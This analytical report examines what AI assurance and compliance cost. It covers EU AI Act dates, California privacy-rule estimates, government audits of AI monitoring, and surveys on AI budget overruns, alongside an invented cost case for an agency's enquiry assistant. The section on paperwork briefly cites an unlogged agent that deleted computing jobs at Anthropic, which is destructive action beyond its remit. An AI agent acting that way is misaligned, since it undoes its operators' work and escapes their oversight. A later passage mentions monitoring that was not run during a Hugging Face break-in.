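The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The German AI Association (2026), an industry group, complained that companies could not plan around a start date that depended on a later decision by the Commission, and asked for fixed dates. The amending law adopted in 2026 sets the dates at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under safety rules. Until the rules apply, researchers can measure what firms spend on preparing but can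 only forecast the cost of complying.

### California's shrinking estimate

California has produced two cost estimates, a year apart, for a package of new privacy rules. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) put the first-year cost at $3.5 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives a ten-year total for the version the agency adopted in July 2025.

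| Part of the package | First year, 2024 estimate | Ten years, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0–2.1 billion | $3.44 billion |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $448 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | $328 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $621 million |
| Total | about $3.5 billion | $4.83 billion |

Most of the $3.5 billion had little to do with AI. The rules on automated decisions made up 24% of it, or 30% including all the risk assessments, some of which concern other uses of personal data.

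The $835 million was a rough estimate. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each business would need four to six hours a day for 60 working days at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 in total. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law used automated decisions, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of them and averaged the results, which ranged from $286 million to $1.7 billion.

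Genest and Williams (2024) argued that the estimate was too low in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce. They objected that the hourly rates left out health insurance, pensions and other benefits, which add 30% or more to wages. Including benefits would add over $1 billion to the cost of the whole package. They also noted that the estimate ignored firms based outside California, and that it covered the programming needed to let people opt out of automated decisions but not the staff needed to decide those cases by hand. The Chamber had an interest in a high figure because its members would have to pay for compliance, but the point about staff is strong. If 1,000 people a year opted out and each case took a person 30 minutes at $50 an hour, a business would spend $25,000 a year, about as much as its estimated first-year cost.

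Genest and Williams also found an inconsistency in the baseline. Behnke and colleagues treated much of the work on risk assessments as already required by existing law when they estimated costs, but they counted large reductions in cybercrime as benefits of the new rules. If firms already had to do the work, its benefits belong in the baseline along with its costs.

The agency then narrowed the rules to technology that replaces, or nearly replaces, human judgement in significant decisions about people. According to the National Law Review, this cut the estimated cost of the automated-decision rules by 83%. The whole reduction comes from the number of businesses that must comply, which also fell by 83%, from a 2024 average of about 30,500 to 5,233. There is no sign in the agency's estimate that compliance became cheaper for the businesses still covered.

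The agency also cut the estimated hours for all cybersecurity audits by 30%, because it decided that existing law already required every business to have reasonable security. Together with the narrower scope and lighter duties, this halved the package's estimated ten-year cost, which had been $9.7 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of all the rules together at $6,058 to $65,312 initially and $20,431 a year afterwards for a typical business.

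### Banks and their models

Banks have had to revalidate their models for much longer. In 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the models banks use to set prices, grant loans and measure risk. It asked that people who had not built a model check its reasoning, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. Banks were to review every model at least once a year, though a review could conclude that the last full validation was still good enough. In April 2026 the regulators replaced this guidance with a version that leaves more to each bank's judgement and does not cover generative AI.

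The regulators published no cost estimate with the 2011 guidance, so after fifteen years there is still no official figure to compare with the European and Californian ones. The cost grows with the number of models. A bank that spent 100 hours a year on each of 500 models, at $100 an hour, would pay $5 million a year.

It is hard to say how much of that the guidance would have caused. A bank that lends on the advice of a faulty model loses its own money, so it has good reason to check the model anyway. When the enquiry assistant gives wrong advice, the public bears much of the loss. A rule requiring the agency to check its system would probably add more work than the same rule at a bank, and might also prevent more harm.

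### Paperwork and finding faults

A large compliance budget can still pay for little testing. In the 2021 study, records and information for users take up 44% of the staff hours. The requirement for robustness and accuracy, which includes most of the testing, accounts for €10,733 (37%) of the €29,277, including security testers and a share of the extra post. In the outside conformity assessment, testing accounts for €7,600 of the €23,000, and the rest pays for preparing and reading documents and auditing records.

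The split is not exact. Writing a plain explanation of an accuracy score counts towards accuracy but finds no faults, while checking training data often finds some. Tracing a fault can also depend on records, as shown when an unlogged agent deleted computing jobs at Anthropic.

The German AI Association argues that excessive rules on quality management divert money from safety testing to documents and consultants. The association represents the companies that pay for compliance, and its evidence comes from interviews rather than financial accounts, but the risk is real for any organisation with a fixed budget. If the agency took the $75,000 a year for the compliance work described below from its testing budget, that budget would fall by 60%.

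California's revisions made its rules cheaper to follow but also reduced the checking they require. Under the earlier draft, a business could refuse some requests to opt out of automated decisions on hiring, admissions or work allocation only if it had evaluated the system to ensure it worked and did not discriminate. The final rules require that the system work and not unlawfully discriminate, but they no longer require the evaluation. A business that skips it saves money but may not know whether it qualifies to refuse those requests.

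### The enquiry assistant's compliance line

An assistant that only explains permits and deadlines would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act. It could become high-risk if the agency let it decide who qualifies for a benefit. California's rules would not apply to it because they cover businesses, not public bodies. The figures below are invented for a case in which the agency is in the EU, the law treats the assistant as high-risk, and the agency is responsible for it as the provider.

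| Item | One-off cost (invented) | Yearly cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | $200,000 | $55,000 |
| Technical documents and registration | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Conformity assessment by the agency's own staff | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $75,000 |

Over five years this comes to $625,000, or $125,000 a year, which is about one cent per conversation and 21% of the yearly serving cost. In the lifecycle formula, the $250,000 belongs under *F* (set-up) and the $75,000 a year under *M* (labour).

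The line leaves out testing, red-teaming, logs and human review because the agency already pays for them under other headings. The law would require much of this work, so adding the full €29,277 from the 2021 study would count some of it twice. If the agency already had a quality management system for its other services and could extend it for half the price, the one-off cost would fall to $150,000. If the assistant turned out not to be high-risk, almost the whole line would disappear, so the agency should settle that question before hiring anyone to write procedures.

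## What have government auditors found?

Most estimates of the cost of regulation are forecasts, but government auditors look at what public bodies have already done. They can also ask for contracts and internal records that researchers rarely see. Their reports describe many cases in which testing or monitoring was missing, but give very few figures for what testing or monitoring cost.

### Thirteen purchases in the United States

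Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. These were the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible as well as officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce.

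Officials at all five agencies said that AI costs were hard to understand and that continuous testing was hard to arrange. They all agreed partly because of how GAO selected the problems. GAO started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, sorted them into six groups, and then checked that each group applied to all five agencies. It did not estimate what any of the problems cost. Its sample was small and deliberately varied, so it can't show how often the problems occur.

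### Running costs that buyers overlook

Officials from Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the US Army, warned GAO that buyers overlook later infrastructure costs. They also said that programme staff know how to buy hardware but find it hard to predict what cloud services and computing power will cost. They added that the usual pattern of developing a system for five years and then moving it to operation and maintenance does not suit AI. A budget based on that pattern would probably allow too little for changes and retesting after the fifth year.

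Another Army team spotted a large running cost before signing a contract. It was looking for AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle, and received proposals to license the software for around $300,000 per vehicle per year. For the whole fleet, that would have come to more than $500 million a year on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected these terms and is looking for a cheaper form of licence. GAO doesn't say how much of the $300,000, if any, would have paid for testing or support.

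The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped a project before it reached that stage. Its SoKat tool searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts so that crisis staff could respond. The department retired the tool in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Stopping early was arguably a success for assurance, but staff did not write down what they had learned. The department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention, and the teams working on them might have to pay to learn the same lessons again.

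### Testing that the contract left out

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. FEMA used an existing contract because negotiating a new one would have taken too long to meet its deadlines. The existing contract limited the terms FEMA could add, and officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA could presumably have tested the tool itself, but it would have had to find the staff and money.

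FEMA also bought a tool that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images. Staff found that it did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so other FEMA teams using the same contract might not have known. FEMA had retired both tools by February 2026. GAO does not give the reasons, so the lack of testing or records may not have been the cause.

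Some agencies acquire AI without asking for it. GSA bought software to track the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a chatbot as an extra. GAO warns that when a purchase includes no terms about AI, the agency faces a greater risk of unexpected costs and drift. The agency also has to monitor a new system that it hasn't budgeted for.

Testing requires specialists, so money alone would not solve these problems. Officials buying software to detect unusual activity on computer networks said a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed their work. Another team, buying a tool to help assess veterans' benefit claims, lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor.

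### Learning from earlier spending

Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in satellite and other geospatial images, shows how an agency can improve its cost estimates. It began without clear written requirements because the Department of Defense wanted the technology quickly, and officials could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries they needed. They added performance measures to later contracts and now try out several vendors on small contracts before committing to larger ones. They also studied their AI costs over time and used them to estimate the programme's full cost, including the cost of keeping the system running. GAO gives no figures from that estimate, but the method should work for any programme that has kept records of its spending.

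GSA repeatedly tests AI models to decide what to buy. Its USAi platform gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies, and staff run the same set of tests on leading models over time. Officials told GAO they need the results to judge whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices.

Likewise, if a new model raised the enquiry assistant's serving cost from five to eight cents per conversation, the agency would pay an extra $360,000 a year. Running its 500 scenarios on the new model would cost a few hundred dollars in computing and could show that the answers are no better.

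### What federal buyers must now do

The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) sets rules for federal agencies that buy AI. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. It does not cover national security systems or ordinary commercial products with some AI features, such as word processors. The table shows how firmly the provisions that affect assurance are worded.

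| Provision | Strength |
|---|---|
| The contract lets the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months | Must |
| Independent evaluations use the agency's own test data, which the vendor should not see | Must |
| The vendor gives the agency enough access and time to test, or runs the tests under close supervision | Must |
| The vendor meets performance standards before releasing a new version, or returns to the old one | Encouraged |
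| The vendor gives notice before adding new AI features | Should consider |
| The agency periodically compares the system's value with its running costs | Should, where practicable |
| The agency sets criteria for ending its use | Should, where practicable |

The strongest rules give agencies the right to test, while those on running costs and when to stop are weaker. None of these rules requires an agency to set aside money or staff for the testing its contracts allow, so an agency could include every compulsory term and never run a test after awarding the contract.

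Keeping test data from the vendor is also hard when the vendor hosts the model. To test the enquiry assistant, the agency has to send its questions to the vendor's computers. The Office of Management and Budget requires contracts to ban vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, but the agency has to either trust the vendor to comply or replace its questions regularly.

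All 44 contracts and agreements in GAO's review were signed before these rules took effect, so they can't show whether the rules work. GAO found that the four agencies had no requirement to collect lessons from their AI purchases, although the rules call for agencies to share what they learn. It recommended that each agency introduce such a requirement. All four agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendations as open.

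### More systems, with limited budgets

Federal agencies' monitoring needs are likely to grow quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. More than half of these were still being planned, purchased or developed, so most of the cost of monitoring them lay ahead. Agencies also reported difficulty getting enough money and technical resources for generative AI.

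The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 40 uses of AI in 2023 and 229 in 2024. *Veterans Affairs* (Harris, 2025), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, notes that the department requested about $7.3 billion for IT in 2026, about 4% less than the year before, and planned to cut 931 full-time posts. Any extra staff for monitoring would have to come from this smaller workforce. These figures don't show that the department cut monitoring, because the budget covers all its computer systems and the department linked the cuts to automation and better ways of working.

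### Fourteen models at Australia's tax office

In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office published an audit of AI at the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 of its own models in use in May 2024. The auditors looked closely at 14 that the tax office had introduced since July 2023, most of them designed to identify people, businesses or tax agents who might be reporting too little tax.

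The auditors found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of the 14 models. Only one had technical measures of its performance. The tax office said such measures were difficult to develop for ten of the models, which look for patterns in data that nobody has labelled with the right answers. It also had no evidence of tracking whether the models saved staff time or increased revenue. It had evaluated one of the models, although all had been in use for less than a year.

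The auditors found that the tax office did some monitoring of an older group of models, which check claims for work-related expenses. Reviewers changed at least one claim in 98% to almost 100% of the completed cases that two of these models had selected. The enquiry assistant's classifier does far worse, with only 1.6% of its flags correct. Like the classifier's figure, these rates do not measure how many wrong claims the models missed. The tax office had recorded results from before it introduced the models, but its regular reports did not compare them with the models' results.

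The Australian National Audit Office also directly links missing monitoring to a lack of resources, which is rare. The tax office had no central register of its models, so gathering information about them was manual, slow and expensive. It plans to have a register and a standard system of performance monitoring by December 2026. In June 2024, it rated the project that includes this work "amber", meaning problems were under review, because of funding pressures and a lack of people with the right skills. A model introduced in July 2023 could therefore be in use for more than three years before the standard system is ready. The tax office did tell staff in May 2024 to monitor performance regularly and review models every six months.

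Other Australian public bodies may have similar gaps. The law firm Mallesons' *AI governance in government* cites the auditors' finding that, of the 56 bodies that used AI in 2023–24, 36 had policies for governing it and only 15 had policies for assurance. Bodies without a policy may still test their systems, and those with one may not fund the work.

### A Dutch survey of 433 systems

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had stopped using. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use. For 42 of the 120 (35%), the organisation did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

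Organisations also had no risk assessment, or did not know whether they had one, for 155 of the 287 systems in use or on trial. Some said it was too early for an assessment because they still had to establish in a trial how the system would work. Many said that full assessments took a lot of time, and some used a short checklist first to decide whether they needed one. One organisation complained that its developers spent much of their time accounting for their work instead of building systems. Managers with a fixed number of developers may well see assurance as competing with development.

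Organisations named limited budgets and too few staff among the obstacles to using AI, but the evidence that these shortages ended good projects is weak. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit's English summary, reports that 82 of 141 discontinued systems had performed as expected or better, and that the reasons for ending them included a lack of capacity for further development. However, the full Dutch report shows that 121 of the 141 were experiments and that organisations gave reasons for ending only some of them. Capacity was "sometimes" the problem, and other reasons included poor predictions and negative legal advice.

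The Algemene Rekenkamer did not check any of these answers. If an organisation said it did not know how well a system worked, it may have had no monitoring, or the person filling in the form may not have known about the monitoring.

### Early plans in the UK

Many UK public bodies had little AI to monitor when the National Audit Office surveyed them for a 2024 report. *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* reports that AI was not yet widely used, but 70% of the bodies surveyed were piloting or planning it. Departments were also at an early stage in working out how to govern it.

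The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) says that testing AI at scale must be extremely rigorous and takes time and money. It tells audit committees to ask whether their organisation has planned and resourced this testing. The guide also warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. If that happened, a budget that covered testing only during the pilot would run out just as the public began to rely on the system.

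The guide also says AI is unlikely to free up much money to pay for this work, because it saves time in small, scattered amounts, as it did for the nurses in Taiwan. The guide gives advice and does not show how many public bodies have paid for testing.

### Why the audits cannot measure underfunding

The audits mostly record what officials said and which controls were missing. A control may be missing because managers refused to pay for it, couldn't find anyone to carry it out, or never thought of it. Officials who want a larger budget also have a reason to blame a lack of money.

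The Australian National Audit Office found poor record-keeping throughout its audit, and the tax office could not find earlier advice from its own internal auditors on gaps in how it governed AI. Some staff may have checked their models without writing it down, but unrecorded checks are of little use to anyone who later has to decide whether to repair or retire a model.

To show that an agency spent too little on assurance, an auditor would need to know what it planned to spend, what it spent, and how much of the work it completed. Suppose the enquiry assistant's budget has $180,000 for reviewing 60,000 flagged conversations, but the accounts show spending of only $90,000. The auditor couldn't tell from the accounts whether the reviewers read every conversation in half the expected time or read only half of the conversations.

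Few public bodies seem to have cost records detailed enough for such a comparison. The National Audit Office's *Government urged to improve cost data to help boost public service productivity*, which is about public services in general, reports that departments know their total costs but that some do not understand in detail what makes them high. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) promises to monitor the lifecycle costs of the AI that the agency itself uses, but acknowledges that the agency has yet to develop processes to track those costs and link them to its budget and accounts.

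### The enquiry assistant's cost-tracking line

The agency decides to keep the records an auditor would need. As before, the figures are invented. Twenty people in several departments do some assurance work, and each spends five minutes a week, 48 weeks a year, recording their hours by activity.

| Item | Hours a year | Yearly cost at $100 an hour (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Recording hours by activity | 80 | $8,000 |
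| Comparing spending and completed work with the plan, four times a year | 40 | $4,000 |
| Yearly review of whether the assistant is still worth its cost | 80 | $8,000 |
| Total | 200 | $20,000 |

This comes to less than a fifth of a cent per conversation, or about 3% of the yearly serving cost, and belongs under *M* (labour) in the lifecycle formula. The records have to include the hours and the number of conversations reviewed, tests run and faults repaired. After a year or two, the agency could replace many of its budget assumptions with its own figures, as Maven did.

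## Do organisations systematically budget too little for assurance?

The claim that organisations budget too little for assurance may mean any of three things: their estimates leave assurance out, they spend more on it than they budgeted, or they spend less on it than would be worthwhile, whatever the budget allowed. Government auditors have found many systems without monitoring, but that alone doesn't show that the budgets were too small.

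Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose the agency's approved budget includes nothing for reviewing the enquiry assistant's flagged conversations, but staff in the complaints department read them all anyway. The estimate left out a cost, but the work still happened. Or suppose the agency budgets $246,000 for monitoring and spends all of it. It has kept to its budget, but it has still spent too little if another $50,000 would have prevented $200,000 of harm.

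| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Omission: estimates leave assurance out | A sample of approved estimates, checked for assurance items |
| Overrun: assurance costs more than the budget | Budgeted and actual assurance costs for the same systems |
| Underspending: more assurance would be worth its cost | The cost of extra assurance and the value of the harm it would prevent |

The problem is systematic only if the errors also run mostly in one direction across many organisations, so a few striking cases are not enough to show it.

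### Do estimates leave assurance out?

The best evidence comes from medicine, because health economists publish their estimates in enough detail for others to check. *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues, Value in Health, 2026) reviews 117 economic evaluations of medical AI. Most concluded that the AI saved money or was good value, but only 28% included the cost of putting the system into use, and only 57% included the cost of operating it.

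These shares don't separate assurance from other costs. Operating costs can include licences, computing and technical support, so an evaluation could include operating costs but leave out monitoring. Some of the gaps reflect how new the technology was. In 63% of the studies, the tool was at level 4 or 5 on a nine-level readiness scale. Researchers can't record the running costs of a tool that no hospital uses yet, although they could have estimated them.

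Studies of eye screening show how the omission happens. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 analyses of AI that screens for eye damage caused by diabetes. Most counted the AI's cost as a price per screening, such as $3.52 in one Chinese study. That price may cover the vendor's testing and support but is unlikely to cover the clinic's checks. One American study listed ongoing support separately, at $10,000 per site for 12 months, the same as the cost of acquiring the system. If support cost that much every year, five years of it would cost five times as much as acquiring the system.

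Estimates can leave out benefits too. Most of the 18 analyses ignored the possibility that more patients attend follow-up appointments after an AI screening, which may have made the AI look worse than it was. However, in a wider review of 19 studies, *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, El Arab and Al Moosa (2025) found that the studies often under-reported infrastructure spending and may have overstated the economic benefits.

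A hospital's finance department may budget for upkeep that an academic economic evaluation left out. The evidence about actual budgets is mostly testimony. Project Linchpin's officials warned that buyers overlook later infrastructure costs, and the hospital technology leader described permanent duties missing from a business case. In *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026), David Menninger of the research firm ISG says that the biggest governance cost in many companies has been adding controls to AI systems late. If he is right, leaving assurance out of the first estimate can raise its eventual cost as well as hide it.

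The omission of running costs from published evaluations is therefore well documented, and real budgets probably often omit assurance. An auditor could test this directly and fairly cheaply by reading 100 approved AI budgets and counting how many include money for testing, monitoring and requalification.

### Do AI budgets overrun?

Most of the evidence on overruns comes from surveys by companies that sell software or advice. Bacudo (2026), in *Finance leaders wary of fair AI pricing, survey finds*, reports a survey by the spend-management company SpendHound. The market-research company IDC reports its own survey in *Tokenmaxxing Is Dead. The Governance Gap Isn’t* (2026), and the consulting firm McKinsey reports its own in *The cost of intelligence*. DataRobot's *The Hidden AI Tax* (2025) presents a survey that IDC ran and DataRobot paid for. The trade publication CFO Dive covers a survey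 by the security firm WitnessAI, and Channel Insider's *AI Cost Overruns Force Board Escalations and Spending Freezes* covers one by Mavvrik.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpendHound | 172 finance and procurement executives | 46% exceeded their AI budget in 2025 | Spend management |
| IDC | Organisations in the Middle East, Türkiye and Africa | 61% exceeded their 2025 budget for AI in the cloud | Market research and advice |
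| McKinsey | Organisations, most of them past the experimental stage | 93% reported exceeding their AI budgets | Consulting |
| DataRobot | 318 senior decision-makers at organisations with over 1,000 employees | 96% of those deploying generative AI found costs higher than expected | A platform for AI agents |
| WitnessAI | 300 business executives in the US | 68% had at least some AI projects over budget | AI security |
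| Mavvrik | Large companies in several industries | 11% forecast their AI costs to within 10% | Software for managing AI costs |

The results vary so much partly because the questions differ. A cost can be higher than a manager expected and still fit the budget. A forecast can also miss because spending was lower than predicted, so the 89% of Mavvrik's respondents who missed by more than 10% need not all have overspent. WitnessAI's figure includes every company with at least one project over budget. A company with ten projects, each with an independent 11% chance of overrunning, would have a 69% chance of at least one overrun. Occasional overruns can't fully explain the figure, though, because 33% of WitnessAI's respondents said their projects mostly or always ran over budget.

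Headlines have also exaggerated some findings. According to WBOC's *AI Bill Shock Hits the Boardroom*, one in four companies in Mavvrik's survey cancelled an AI programme. CFO Dive reports that the figure covers delays as well as cancellations, and applies only to the 62% of companies where an unexpected AI cost had changed a business decision. On that reading, about 16% of all the companies surveyed delayed or cancelled something.

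Unlike most of the surveys, IDC's gives the size of the overruns. Of the organisations that exceeded their budgets, 83% did so by less than 15%, so only about one in ten of all those surveyed overspent by 15% or more. In SpendHound's survey, 37% of respondents also exceeded their budgets for traditional finance and accounting software. The nine-point gap between this figure and the one for AI may reflect a real difference, but with 172 respondents each percentage could easily be off by seven points. CIO Dive cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of organisations exceeded their budgets for cloud storage. Overruns seem to be common wherever the bill depends on use, with or without AI.

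Many companies also lack the records to answer such questions accurately. A survey of 1,303 people by the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) found that roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. McKinsey's consultants say that 20% to 30% of AI spending is often unaccounted for.

None of the surveys measures assurance costs separately. McKinsey attributes overruns mainly to unpredictable use, charges that rise with use, and employees who pick expensive models by default. DataRobot comes closest to assurance by listing "hallucination remediation", or correcting answers that a model has made up, among the top unexpected costs of agents, but it gives no amount. In WitnessAI's survey, 30% of respondents said that unmanaged or poorly governed use of AI had led to overruns, which suggests that too little control can be expensive.

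### What older IT projects show

Research on IT projects in general uses much better data. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,392 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. It gives the ratio of actual to estimated cost for 4,677 of them. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project cost what its planners had expected, but the mean was 1.8, an overrun of 80%.

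A small group of projects accounts for the difference. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023), in *Author's clarification*, state that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects cost more than estimated and 495 (10.6%) cost more than double. The costs of those 495 roughly follow a power law, in which very large values are rare but far more common than under the familiar bell curve:

Share of these projects with a ratio above *x* = (*x*/2)^−1.3

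The average of this distribution is 2 × 1.3/0.3, or about 8.7, so these projects overran by an average of 7.7 times their budgets. They make up 10.6% of all projects, and multiplying 7.7 by 10.6% gives about 0.8, which accounts for the entire average overrun. The other 89% of projects came out close to their estimates on average. The most extreme project, a small piece of workflow software, had a budget of $1,500 and cost $425,000. It alone adds six percentage points to the average overrun.

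Two related studies found much the same pattern. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) examined 1,355 public-sector projects with an average cost of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun but took 24% longer than planned. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier), a sixth of the projects had cost overruns averaging 200%.

Whether IT budgets are systematically too low therefore depends on whether we measure the typical project or total spending. A single project will probably finish close to budget. But if a government ran hundreds of projects with equal budgets, and they followed this pattern, it would spend 80% more than planned. Actual overruns may be worse, because only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to provide data, and the sample excludes abandoned projects.

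Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme cases arise because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can set off faults in many others. They tested this only in a simulation. The same kind of dependence creates technical debt in AI systems, so extreme costs seem plausible there too. However, the data exclude maintenance and operation, and therefore almost everything an organisation spends on assurance after launch.

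Organisations often exceed their AI budgets, usually by modest amounts, but there is no good evidence that assurance is the reason. Overruns are also a poor sign of whether an organisation spends enough on assurance, because one that skipped all its monitoring would find it easier to stay within budget.

### Is more assurance worth paying for?

Underspending is the hardest claim to test, because it requires an estimate of the harm that more spending would have prevented. Most of the available evidence is opinion about budgets and staffing. ISACA, a professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals, whose work overlaps with AI assurance. It found that 43% considered their privacy budget underfunded and 36% considered it appropriate. Half expected a cut within a year. The median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, although part of that change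 could be because different people answered the survey.

Opinions about whether a budget is large enough are weak evidence, because the people who rely on it have an interest in calling it too small and the people who set it may prefer to believe that it is enough. In Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026), 96% of finance chiefs were somewhat or very confident in their company's framework for governing AI. But Mavvrik's survey found little correlation between companies' ratings of their own cost-governance maturity and the accuracy of their AI cost forecasts. In another Deloitte survey, *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026), most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause their use of AI if it exceeded approved cost limits. They might be just as slow to stop a system that was giving harmful advice.

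Assurance work left undone is better evidence of underbudgeting than opinion is. The audits in Australia and the Netherlands found that the operators of many systems could not show how well those systems worked. In a survey of 185 managers of business change for an industry conference, only 46% said their organisation had a policy for governing AI, and 27% said it had neither a policy nor plans for one (Bacudo, 2026, *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind*). Writing a policy costs little compared with monitoring a system, so a shortage of money probably isn't the main reason these organisations lack one.

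Skipping an assurance check doesn't prove that an organisation is underspending, because some checks would cost more than the harm they prevent. The strongest individual examples of underspending are those in which a cheap check would have stopped an expensive failure. The break-in at Hugging Face is one, since OpenAI had monitoring software but was not running it on the tests concerned. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which suggests that it considered the earlier level inadequate.

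This reasoning relies partly on hindsight. After a failure, investigators can easily name the check that would have caught it, but they don't see the thousands of checks elsewhere that would have found nothing. A fair estimate has to include what those checks would have cost.

### Why budgets might be too small

Organisations could plausibly budget too little for several reasons, although there is no direct proof that they do. Optimism is the most familiar reason, but planners can also underestimate by budgeting for the most likely cost instead of the average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that IT estimates usually described the "most likely" case, with at most 15% added for surprises. When a few outcomes are extremely expensive, the most likely cost is well below the average. In the enquiry assistant's incident line, the most likely cost is $120,000 a year, because there is a 95% chance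 of no large loss, but the average is $220,000. An agency that budgeted for the most likely year would set aside 45% less than the average cost, even if every figure it used was correct.

Planners can also underestimate costs after a pilot, because pilots need so little upkeep. Suppose the agency tried the assistant for three months with 10,000 conversations a month. At the same flag rate, reviewers would read about 50 flagged conversations a month at a cost of $150, compared with $15,000 a month at full scale. The whole pilot would include only about three harmful conversations and would end before the first planned update. In a 2025 interview with CFO Dive, Mavvrik's chief executive predicted "huge cost overruns" in the first half of 2026, as companies put many of their pilots into full use. The share of companies in Mavvrik's surveys that forecast costs to within 10% did fall, from 15%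 to 11%, but that is a small change and Mavvrik profits from worries about cost.

Split budgets add to the problem. IDC found that engineers usually notice unexpected costs as they happen but don't control the budget, while finance departments, which do, may not see those costs until an invoice arrives weeks later. Only one chief executive in five had created a separate budget line for AI, and 22% of respondents to SpendHound (2026) said that no single person owned the AI budget. Assurance is even easier to lose track of than AI spending as a whole, as the "responsibility vacuum" in hospital monitoring shows. The team that builds a system may also save money by taking shortcuts that another department later has to fix.

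The incentive to spend is weaker still when outsiders bear the harm. For example, the agency using the enquiry assistant could review 1,000 or 5,000 flags a month. Reviewing the extra flags costs $400 for each additional harmful case found, and finding a case prevents about $1,000 of harm. But if the agency compensates people for only a fifth of their losses, each missed case costs it about $200, so it would spend less overall by stopping at 1,000 flags. It would save $12,000 a month on reviews and pay $6,000 more in compensation, while the public would bear another $24,000 in losses.

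Competition also pushes organisations to budget too little for assurance when a delay would let a rival get ahead, which is how Benton explains low safety spending at frontier AI companies. Ordinary companies have sometimes rewarded AI use for its own sake, and more use usually means more output to check. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by CFO Dive, found that 41% of respondents would consider incentives and leaderboards that encourage employees to use more AI.

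Finally, the benefits of successful assurance are hard to see. Suppose better monitoring halved the enquiry assistant's yearly chance of a large loss from 5% to 2.5%. The chance of five years without such a loss would rise from 77% to 88%. Most agencies would have a clean record either way, so a manager looking for savings could easily conclude that the monitoring had achieved nothing, even though it had reduced the expected loss by $50,000 a year.

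### The case against

The strongest objection is that organisations already pay for much of their assurance under other names. *Fact-Checking AI is Taking Up More of CFOs' and Finance Teams' Time* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a survey of finance departments in which staff were spending more time checking AI's work. If 50 people each spent an hour a week on this for 48 weeks at $50 an hour, the company would be paying $120,000 a year for assurance out of its finance payroll. Privacy staff may be doing similar work. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had taken on a responsibility outside their existing role, and it lists AI governance among the areas privacy work is expanding into. Sometimes the checking predates the AI, as at the German eye clinic where senior doctors already read every letter.

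Hidden work of this kind supports the claim that estimates omit assurance, but weakens the claim that organisations do too little of it. The work is also limited. For example, a finance officer who checks a report before sending it will catch some of its errors, but nobody in that arrangement is tracking whether the model is getting worse.

Sellers of governance tools produce much of the evidence for a shortfall. Sherman's *AI Governance Efforts Hindered By Organizations’ Lack of Understanding, Budget* reports on a survey by the privacy association IAPP and Credo AI, which sells such tools. In that survey, 77% of participants said their organisation was working on AI governance, and 49% pointed to a lack of understanding within the organisation, which a larger budget would not necessarily fix.

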